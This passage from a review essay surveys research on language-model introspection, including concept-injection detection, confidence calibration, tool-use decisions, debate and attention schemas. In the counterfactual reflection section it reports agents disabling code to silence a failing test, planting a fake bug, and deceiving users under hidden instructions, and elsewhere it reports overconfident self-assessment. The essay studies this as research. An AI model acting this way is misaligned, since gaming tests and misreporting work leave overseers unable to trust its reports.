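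Zou and colleagues argue that their task meets Lindsey's four conditions. It measures accuracy directly, moving the injection changes the report, and the model answers before it has written anything. They claim only indirect evidence for the fourth condition, metacognitive representation: when the gate heads are off, information about the location isn't enough to produce a report. This rules out a direct route from the injection to the label, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own state, since a burglar alarm can require both a sensor and a switch to be on without representing its own state.

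They also argue that the models respond to what was injected, not just to any disturbance, because the models located random vectors of the same length less than 7% of the time. This comparison is uneven because the researchers searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best but did not select the random vectors in the same way. Their comparison of these concepts with ones the models located poorly gives a better clue. The successful concepts changed the inputs to the gate heads only slightly more, but the changes were much better matched to what those heads read.

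### More detected than reported

A model that answers "no" by default might detect an injection and still deny it. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tested this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel injected a concept vector only while the model read the first message and a short prepared reply, then removed the vector and asked about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only by attending to its earlier computations. After an injection of "cat", it still answered "no", but the probability of "yes" rose from 0.15% to 0.52%.

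When Vogel added an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 53%. The probability reached only 4% with meaningless filler of the same length, and 22% with the explanation plus a false statement about the injection's location.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended this to nine concepts, and accurate information in the prompt again helped greatly. They also used the logit lens to trace the answer through the network's 64 layers. They injected the concepts at layers 21 to 42, but the probability of "yes" began to rise only around layer 48. It approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They offer three possible explanations, none of which they tested: post-training may have taught the model to deny such things, claims of introspection by an AI may be rare in its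 training text, or the model may fall back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar. In Vogel's measurements, part of the late rise also appeared, more weakly, without any injection, which is a reason for caution.

It is also unclear why the information in the prompt helps. The model was most accurate, at 84%, when the researchers replaced the explanation with filler and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer that question from the concept's direct effect on its processing, without detecting any interference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

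Macar and colleagues tested whether a model's tendency to refuse suppresses its reports of injections. Earlier work had found a direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction, Gemma's detection rate for fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

A lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain the whole change. The log-odds of "yes" after an injection rose by about 2.7. The same increase would raise a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to about 7%, and a small set of control trials could easily miss the original 0.5%. In that case, Gemma became more likely to report the injections it detected but no better at detecting them, as we would expect if refusal training had suppressed its reports.

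In another experiment, they trained a single bias vector and added it to one layer in every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75% and detection with the concept correctly named rose by 55%, with no false alarms. The paper reports these gains in the same format as the 53%, so they are probably percentage points too. A vector that is identical in every trial carries no information about which trials contain an injection, so the model must already have had that information.

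Models fail to report some internal states even when researchers ask about them in many ways. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a pain state injected into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, no method of asking produced more reports of pain than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

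### Training models to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts. In half the detection examples, the model had to name an injected concept. The other half contained no injection, a random vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The table shows the results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named after training |
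|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. One 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter one, so performance doesn't depend only on size.

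Rivera and Africa had expected detection to be learnable. If Σ describes how activations normally vary (their covariance), then for a vector v at strength α, the best simple detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

An injection should therefore be easier to detect if it is stronger or points in a direction in which activations rarely vary. The formula predicts a sharp threshold, and Gemma's detection rate did rise from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

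They also expected a detector trained on one family of vectors to miss others. The researchers had built the training vectors by subtracting average activations, as Lindsey did. Gemma detected 91% of vectors made with logistic regression, which gives similar directions, but only 1% of those made with principal components, which gives quite different ones, although all the vectors had the same length. This shows that Gemma had learned to recognise a family of vectors rather than disturbances in general.

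Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections in Llama 3.1 8B made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about humans breathing underwater. They therefore avoided yes-or-no questions and trained models to say which of ten sentences contained the injection. The training minimises −log p(i), where p(i) is the probability the model gives to the right sentence.

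On 50 new concepts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8-billion-parameter model from 16.8% to 28.3%. These averages cover many layers and strengths, and both larger models already had perfect accuracy at the best combination of layer and strength.

Hahami and colleagues report that the ability carried over to an untrained task, judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but a model that guessed or ignored the injections would score 50%. The original score was well below that, which suggests that the injections were pushing the model toward wrong answers. On average, the training seems to have removed this error without teaching the model to compare strengths.

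### Introspection or a new skill?

A model can't detect injections by recalling stored facts, as it might when reporting its trained preferences, because it has no stored information about whether the current trial contains an injection. A model trained to detect injections has to respond to its activations, so its correct reports meet the basic definition of introspection even if the skill is new.

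The bias vector suggests that training can reveal an ability the model already had. It improved detection even of injections made in layers after the one where the researchers added it, and the layers where injections worked best stayed much the same. In Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma, later layers gradually turn different concept vectors towards a shared direction. The researchers could predict the result with one linear formula, and adding the predicted change at the final layer made a report as likely as the real injection did. Such a formula works nearly as well for the original model, but adding the changes it predicts there to the trained model doesn't trigger a report. Fine-tuning may therefore have redirected an existing process towards the answer "yes".

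However, training also reduced Gemma's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the adapter by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. The trained models were also easier to steer into wrong answers than the originals. They could state that someone had injected a concept, but they didn't use this knowledge to protect their other answers, so it meets only half of the definition of explicit knowledge.

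### Does the circuit represent the model's own state?

The conference abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes concept injection as a setting for studying "metacognitive-style monitoring". The circuit is strong evidence that Gemma's reports are grounded, because changing the gates changes the answer, but it is weaker evidence of second-order representation.

The gates partly fit the general detector of abnormal processing that Singh and colleagues wanted to see, because many different carriers feed into them and Macar and colleagues ruled out the vector's length as the explanation. But the gates also seem to help the model answer "no" to ordinary questions, and some carriers just represent the injected concept. An unusually active feature for granite might weaken the default "no" even if nothing in the network represents that activity as abnormal or as the model's own.

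Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't claim to have found second-order monitoring in Qwen. Macar and colleagues found their circuit in Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that couldn't distinguish an injection from a prompt describing the model as obsessed with a word. Measuring the circuit's gates while Gemma processes that prompt would show whether they respond to it the same way they respond to an injection.

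## Does knowing its own states help a system adapt?

The models that Rivera and Africa trained could report that someone had injected a concept, but they were easier to steer into wrong answers than the originals. So accurate information about its own state doesn't automatically make a system behave better. Many researchers still expect such information to help a system cope with conditions it never met in training. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

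1. Knowledge that exists only inside one procedure can guide only that procedure.
2. New conditions often call for old knowledge in a new combination.
3. If the rest of the system has access to the knowledge, it can reuse it elsewhere, trace an error to one faulty part, and choose between strategies.
4. A system with this access should therefore adapt better than an otherwise similar system without it.

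The simulated robot in the figure-eight maze could use the information in its network only for the one pattern it had learned, which is the problem this argument starts from.

### Why access should help

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that once children have redescribed a skill, they can change one part of it without relearning the rest. Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw a man who doesn't exist. Younger children mostly changed the size or shape of a body part or left one out, while older children also moved parts around or added animal parts.

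Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio made a similar case for artificial networks in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2022). They proposed that people handle unfamiliar situations by keeping knowledge in separate, reusable pieces and bringing only a few into a small workspace at a time. A change in the world usually affects only some pieces. A driver who moves from France to Britain has to learn to keep left but doesn't have to relearn how to brake.

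*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It argues that tools such as search engines solve the problem of storing facts but create a problem of control, because a model that is unaware of its own uncertainty can't tell when to search or how far to trust a result that conflicts with what it already believes.

These versions concern more than one kind of access. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, like Goyal and Bengio, wanted knowledge about the world to be available to more processes. A child can use such knowledge to rearrange a drawing without representing anything about their own mind. An agent that searches because it is unsure needs information about itself, but it could have that information and still be bad at recombining what it knows.

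One objection is that large networks generalise widely although nobody built this access into them. Language models write programs unlike any in their training text, and the mid-sized models in the hotel experiments chose well for their characters while reporting roughly the opposite preferences. One reply is that training may have produced the access without anyone designing it. Removing the contents of Claude's J-space ruined its answers to two-step questions but left much routine processing intact. The reply works for shared access to knowledge about the world, but it doesn't show that Claude benefits from knowing about its own states.

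To show that knowing its own states helps a system adapt, an experiment would have to change the system's access to those states, leave its other abilities alone, and measure how well it handles a new situation. Comparing different models isn't enough, because a more capable model may both have better access to its own states and adapt better without either causing the other. Training networks to predict their own activations comes closer to such an experiment, though the results bear more on cooperation than on adaptation.

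### Robots that model their own bodies

Robots provide the clearest example of a useful self-model. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out the shape of its own body. It made a movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different readings, since the result would rule some of them out. After several rounds, it used the best model to find a way of walking in simulation, then tried it on its real legs.

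When researchers removed part of a robot's leg, the robot revised its self-model and found a different gait. The self-model contributed to this adaptation, because the robot searched for gaits by simulating them on it.

Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson published a successor in 2025, *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*. Their robot arm used video of itself from an ordinary camera to learn a model of its shape and how it moves. It could plan movements with the model and update it after damage.

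A robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues simulated an intact six-legged robot and stored thousands of ways for it to walk. When the real robot was later damaged, it tried a few of them and usually found a working one within two minutes, without identifying which part had broken. The robot still relied on a model of its undamaged body, so a self-model can help a great deal even when it is out of date. A body is also easier to model than a mind, because a camera can record it.

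### Measuring confidence

Confidence is the most practical form of self-access for language models. A model can use it to decide whether to answer, look something up or ask for help, and anyone can check it against the accuracy of the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that psychologists usually describe metacognition as a loop in which a system monitors its own processing and uses the result to control what it does next. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a model's confidence is reliable and whether the model uses it.

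Confidence can be good in two ways. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

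Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 99% for all | 90% for all | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C | 90% for four, 50% for two | 90% for one, 50% for three | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Model C gave 90% confidence to five answers, of which four (80%) were right, and 50% to five others, of which two (40%) were right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.10 in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.10. The six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 right–wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

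Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers to check, and rescaling them can't fix that. Model B's scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but they are so high that anyone who took them at face value would trust every answer. B is easy to repair because rescaling can lower its scores without changing their order.

### Do models know what they know?

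Research on this question largely starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study at Anthropic of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the format was right. A version trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this.

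The researchers also tested whether a model can predict if it will answer a question correctly. They had each model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. On new trivia questions, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on school mathematics problems. Its predictions also changed with the information in the prompt. For example, its predicted chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

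A model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size and design but different training data. Each model was more confident on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could, but the difference was small, about six percentage points.

Later work mostly supports the idea that difficulty explains a lot. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size to predict whether each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. Even when the researchers withheld the answers, so that Qwen couldn't benefit from knowing more facts, they found little sign of privileged access.

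Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do. Using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes on the activations produced by a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Across all questions, another model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the models succeeded and failed on the same questions 75% to 80% of the time. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations were better for factual questions, by about 5%, but no better for mathematics. The advantage may come from memory, since models differ in which facts they have stored, while a hard calculation is probably hard for all of them.

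Those results come from probes, so they show what is in a model's activations rather than what the model can say. Much of the confidence that models report seems to follow how famous the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with whether it had known the fact, while Claude's correlated about equally with both. Among obscure subjects, the models' confidence still correlated with knowing the fact, but only at 0.13, which is about 2% of the variation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found something similar on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but on the rest their difficulty ratings barely tracked their own success.

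Difficulty alone explains most of the result, and possibly all of it in mathematics. For facts, a small part of the result still looks like real self-knowledge.

### Does confidence guide decisions?

Even a weak signal could be useful if a model acts on it. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by having models play a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. After controlling for signs of difficulty such as topic and question length, the correlation between a model's choices and its ability to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better, but few showed this correlation on every set.

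A study of when GPT-4o declines to answer provides stronger evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option not to answer. Its first-round confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than difficulty did, even though the researchers measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own average accuracy over 20 runs. So difficulty doesn't explain when GPT-4o abstains, though it explains much of why its confidence is accurate.

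The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector computed from confident and unconfident trials. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its confidence down as far as possible, and on 7.0% when they pushed it up. This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence. They had picked the trials by comparing Gemma's probability for its best answer with its probability for abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a tendency to abstain.

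The benefit was also modest. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Kumaran and colleagues show that confidence can control a decision, but this supports only part of the argument.

Bad estimates can undo good decision-making. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit is

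p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A model that believes it has a 60% chance of success expects to gain 20 cents, but if its actual chance is 30%, it will lose 40 cents on average. All the models were overconfident, and their choices were roughly rational given their beliefs.

Some models adapted. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those it was offered and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and made almost nothing. Sonnet chose better because it had set a stricter threshold and its estimates were already better than chance. It hadn't become any better at telling which contracts it could complete. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, judging its finished work, predicted success 77% of the time but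 succeeded 22% of the time.

### Information that doesn't reach the decision

A model may also have the information it needs but not act on it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small models made the wrong choice about using a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38% of problems, and Llama 3.2 3B failed to use it when necessary on 39%.

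Probes could often detect from the model's activations whether it needed a tool. Most mistakes arose in turning this signal into action. In the late layers, the directions for needing a tool and for calling one were almost perpendicular. Implicit knowledge has to guide behavior, so if the signal has no influence on the choice, it isn't even implicit knowledge.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an external probe to connect a model's internal states to its behavior. The probe predicted whether the model needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Depending on the prediction, they began the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked much less well, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy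 fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calling tools without calling them.

This is causal evidence that the information is useful once it reaches the decision. However, the researchers supplied the connection between the two, and the probe may have been detecting the difficulty of the task rather than the model's own state. This matters for the claim that self-knowledge helps, but not for saving money on tool calls. The same doubt applies to commercial systems that decide when to search the web, since *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) attributes part of their apparent self-knowledge to the wording of the question.

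Training can teach a model to act on what it knows about its own abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They measured what each model could do by having it attempt every question five times, then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched the results. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score for these decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.80 (out of 1), with no loss of mathematical ability.

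Training the same model to imitate the correct decisions was much worse. When the training examples contained only the decision, the model lost nearly 87% of its ability to solve the problems. When they also contained a stronger model's explanations, it chose to solve 82.4% of questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done slightly better by attempting every question. It had learned its overall success rate without learning to tell which questions it could solve. The model trained with reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

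Yang and colleagues come close to the experiment needed to test the argument, because they improved models' self-assessment while holding ability roughly constant. They also report that the trained models were better at dividing work between a small local model and a stronger cloud model, and that the skill carried over to other datasets. However, some of what the models learned may be how to recognize hard questions.

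### Training what a model would say

Yang and colleagues trained the decision directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces counterfactual reflection training, which trains only what the model would say if someone interrupted it. The idea comes from the J-space, which holds concepts Claude is poised to put into words. If Claude reasons silently with these concepts, then changing what it would say in a situation should change what it does there, even when nobody interrupts it.

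The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random turn. In one case, the model had just disabled part of a program to silence a failing test.
2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The original model wrote a reflection on the situation, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude in its prompt.
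4. They deleted the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reflection without them. Only the words of the reflection counted in training, so the model never saw a demonstration of better behaviour in the task.
5. They tested it on other tasks, without interrupting it or asking it to reflect.

In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. In the other, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win business. Another model scored the answers from 0 (open and honest) to 1 (fully deceptive).

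After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent in the J-space before the model began to answer. The researchers then removed a set of these concepts from both the original and the trained model.

| Model | Fake bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained on reflections, concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

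In the fake-bug test, removing the concepts cancelled nearly all the improvement and didn't affect the original model. The result for hidden instructions is weaker because removing the concepts made both models more deceptive. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must depend on something else.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that training what the model says shaped what it thinks. The fake-bug result supports this, since the concepts the model learned to express also changed what it did when it wasn't expressing them. Such a link isn't guaranteed, because Kocielnik and colleagues changed how models described their appetite for risk without changing the risks they took. It may matter that Claude's reflections were about its current task rather than its general character. It would also help to know whether training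 on the same principles in another form works as well.

The experiment is strong evidence that reportable content can cause better behaviour, but that content was mostly about honesty and the situation, not Claude's internal states. Anyone who read the transcript could have written the same reflection. Researchers could test self-access more directly by using the same method to train a model to say, when interrupted, how likely it is to be wrong. If the model then asked for help at the right moments without being interrupted, and stopped asking when researchers removed its concepts of doubt, its knowledge of its own uncertainty would be causing the requests.

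## Does knowing its own states help systems cooperate?

A model that asks for help when it is likely to be wrong is easier to work with, because its partners know when they can rely on it. Sharing confidence is the best-studied way that access to its own states might help a system cooperate. This access might also make the system easier for others to predict, make its promises more believable, or help it pass on what it has learned.

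### Two people and a faint target

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each person chose alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. When both members were about equally good at the task, the pair did better than either member did alone.

The discussion was necessary. Pairs that could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even when they learned the right answer after every trial. Pairs that could talk benefited even if they never learned the right answer. Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people were sharing how confident they felt on each trial, and that this was enough to produce the benefit.

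*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) explains the idea with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Each umpire's confidence is μ/σ, where μ is how far over the line the foot seemed to be and σ is the typical size of that umpire's errors. The umpires add their confidence values and call a no-ball if the sum is positive. If both typically err by 1 cm, and one saw the foot 2 cm over the line while the other saw it 0.5 cm behind, the sum is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so they call a no-ball.

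If s₁ and s₂ are the two members' sensitivities, which are higher when σ is smaller, the model predicts

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The table compares this with two other ways of settling disagreements, for a better member with a sensitivity of 1.

| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair flips a coin | Pair shares confidence | Pair shares μ and σ separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
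| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.03 |

In the last row, sharing confidence makes the pair worse than its better member. Suppose a good umpire with σ = 1 cm sees the foot 1 cm over the line, and a poor one with σ = 4 cm sees it 6 cm behind. Dividing each distance by σ gives confidences of 1 and −1.5, so the pair adopts the poor umpire's call. The best rule would divide by σ² instead, giving 1 and −0.375, which favours the good umpire, but neither can apply it if they share only their confidence levels.

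The model predicts that sharing confidence helps only if the weaker member has at least about 41% of the better one's sensitivity. The researchers tested this by secretly adding noise to one person's display. Most pairs below this threshold did worse than their better member. Later work reviewed in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* found that pairs also follow the more confident person when that confidence is misleading, and then do worse than one person alone.

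In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) use such results to explain why people can report their confidence. Many animals respond to their own uncertainty, for example by declining a difficult test, and can do so without representing it explicitly. Processes within one brain already have access to this information, but a partner can get it only if it takes a form that people can communicate to each other. On this view, explicit knowledge of one's own reliability exists mainly to benefit groups.

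The experiments show that pairs benefit from being able to report their confidence, but not that this ability evolved for that purpose. The theory does explain why such limited self-knowledge can be enough for cooperation. Shea and colleagues point out that people are badly wrong about what information they use to catch a ball, yet can still tell a teammate how sure they are of catching it.

### Relying on a language model

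A person working with a language model usually has only its words to judge by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's judgements reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

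The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's probability, people's judgements were much closer to the truth. This result is a good reason to put a model's confidence into words, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because the researchers chose the phrases.

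People's final answers didn't improve either. The questions were hard, and participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time, so knowing that the model was unsure was of little use to them.

In another experiment, Li and Steyvers (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) asked 110 people which colour was most common in a cloud of moving dots, then showed them an AI assistant's answer and confidence and let them change their answers. The assistants were simulated, so the researchers could set how often they were right and how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

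| Assistant's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

An assistant that was right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence nearly always distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, helped people more than most of the assistants that were right 66% of the time. But most of the benefit came at levels of discrimination that language models rarely reach. At a discrimination level of 0.76, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured, people did only two percentage points better than with an assistant whose confidence was meaningless.

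Language models also tend to overstate their confidence, especially on hard tasks, though *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they understate it on the easiest ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier findings that models writing in English are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. A person who trusted such a model most when it sounded surest could end up deferring to it when their own judgment was better.

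### Debates between copies

In multi-agent debate, several models, often copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, ran debates among five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary debate was often no better than having the copies vote once without discussion.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let pₜ be the probability that a copy gives the right answer in round t. If every copy gives equal weight to every answer it reads, then on average

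E[pₜ] = pₜ₋₁

so discussion changes minds but is as likely to spread errors as to correct them. If copies are more confident when they are right, and give more weight to confident answers, the expected value goes up from round to round.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer, rewarding scores that matched correctness, and to take the other copies' scores into account. Compared with a simple vote, accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +6.2 percentage points, and the gain was two points or less in 12 of 16 comparisons. To test whether confidence itself mattered, they trained another version only to pick the best answer, without the confidence reward. When both versions started from equally varied answers, the one with the confidence reward did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points.

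This is some of the most direct evidence that better self-assessment helps language models work together, though the effect is small. All five copies were answering the same question, so the models can't have succeeded just by recognising hard questions. Their scores must have reflected something about the particular answer, but that could have been the quality of the written reasoning, which any reader could judge.

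Without such training, a model's confidence in a debate is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), similar agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those given with 60% to 70% confidence. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that when different models debated, their raw confidence scores often failed to show which model knew more.

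None of these studies measured a language model's introspection and then tested whether it made the model a better partner. An experiment could start with two equally able versions of a model, train one to report its states accurately, and confirm that its reports are grounded in those states. Each version would then work with the same partner. In a control condition, the partner would receive the same number of reports from a separate model that had only read the trained model's answers.

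### Being easy to predict

Self-access could also help without any exchange of reports, if learning about itself changed a system in ways that made it easier to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some networks also had to predict their own activations. Training minimised

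L = w_c L_c + w_s · (1/n) Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_c is the error on the main task, aᵢ is the activation of unit i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and the two w's set how much each part counts. Training can reduce the second part by improving the predictions or by making the activations themselves more predictable.

The researchers measured the networks' complexity in two ways. One was how widely the weights in the last layer were spread, since a network with many weights near zero is in effect smaller. The other was the real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of parameters a trained network effectively uses. Both were lower in the networks that predicted themselves, and the threshold generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more in training. Accuracy on the main task usually stayed the same or fell slightly. When self-prediction counted for too much, the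 smallest networks failed to learn the digits.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should be easier for others to predict, and so better partners, just as lions hunt better together if each can anticipate the others. They didn't test this, because no network in the study had a partner. A partner has to predict what a network does rather than its activations, and a simpler network's behavior isn't necessarily easier to predict.

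The idea comes from the attention schema theory of Michael Graziano, one of the paper's authors. According to this theory, the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, to help control that attention, and it uses the same mechanisms to work out what other people are attending to. The schema is a second-order representation because it represents the system's own attention.

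In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of connecting attention to an internal controller in agents that played cooperative games, such as avoiding ghosts or cleaning a maze. The agents whose controller learned to predict and adjust their own attention did best, including in conditions that differed from training. However, Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

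In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested more directly whether an attention schema makes agents easier to interpret. They recorded one network's attention while it classified images, then scrambled half of the recordings. They trained a second network to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

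| Network that produced the attention | Network that judged it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Schema | 80.9% |
| Schema | No schema | 70.6% |
| No schema | Schema | 54.6% |
| No schema | No schema | 52.8% |

Having a schema made a network slightly better at judging other networks and much easier for them to judge. It didn't help with classifying images or learning a second image task, so the schema didn't just make networks more capable in general.

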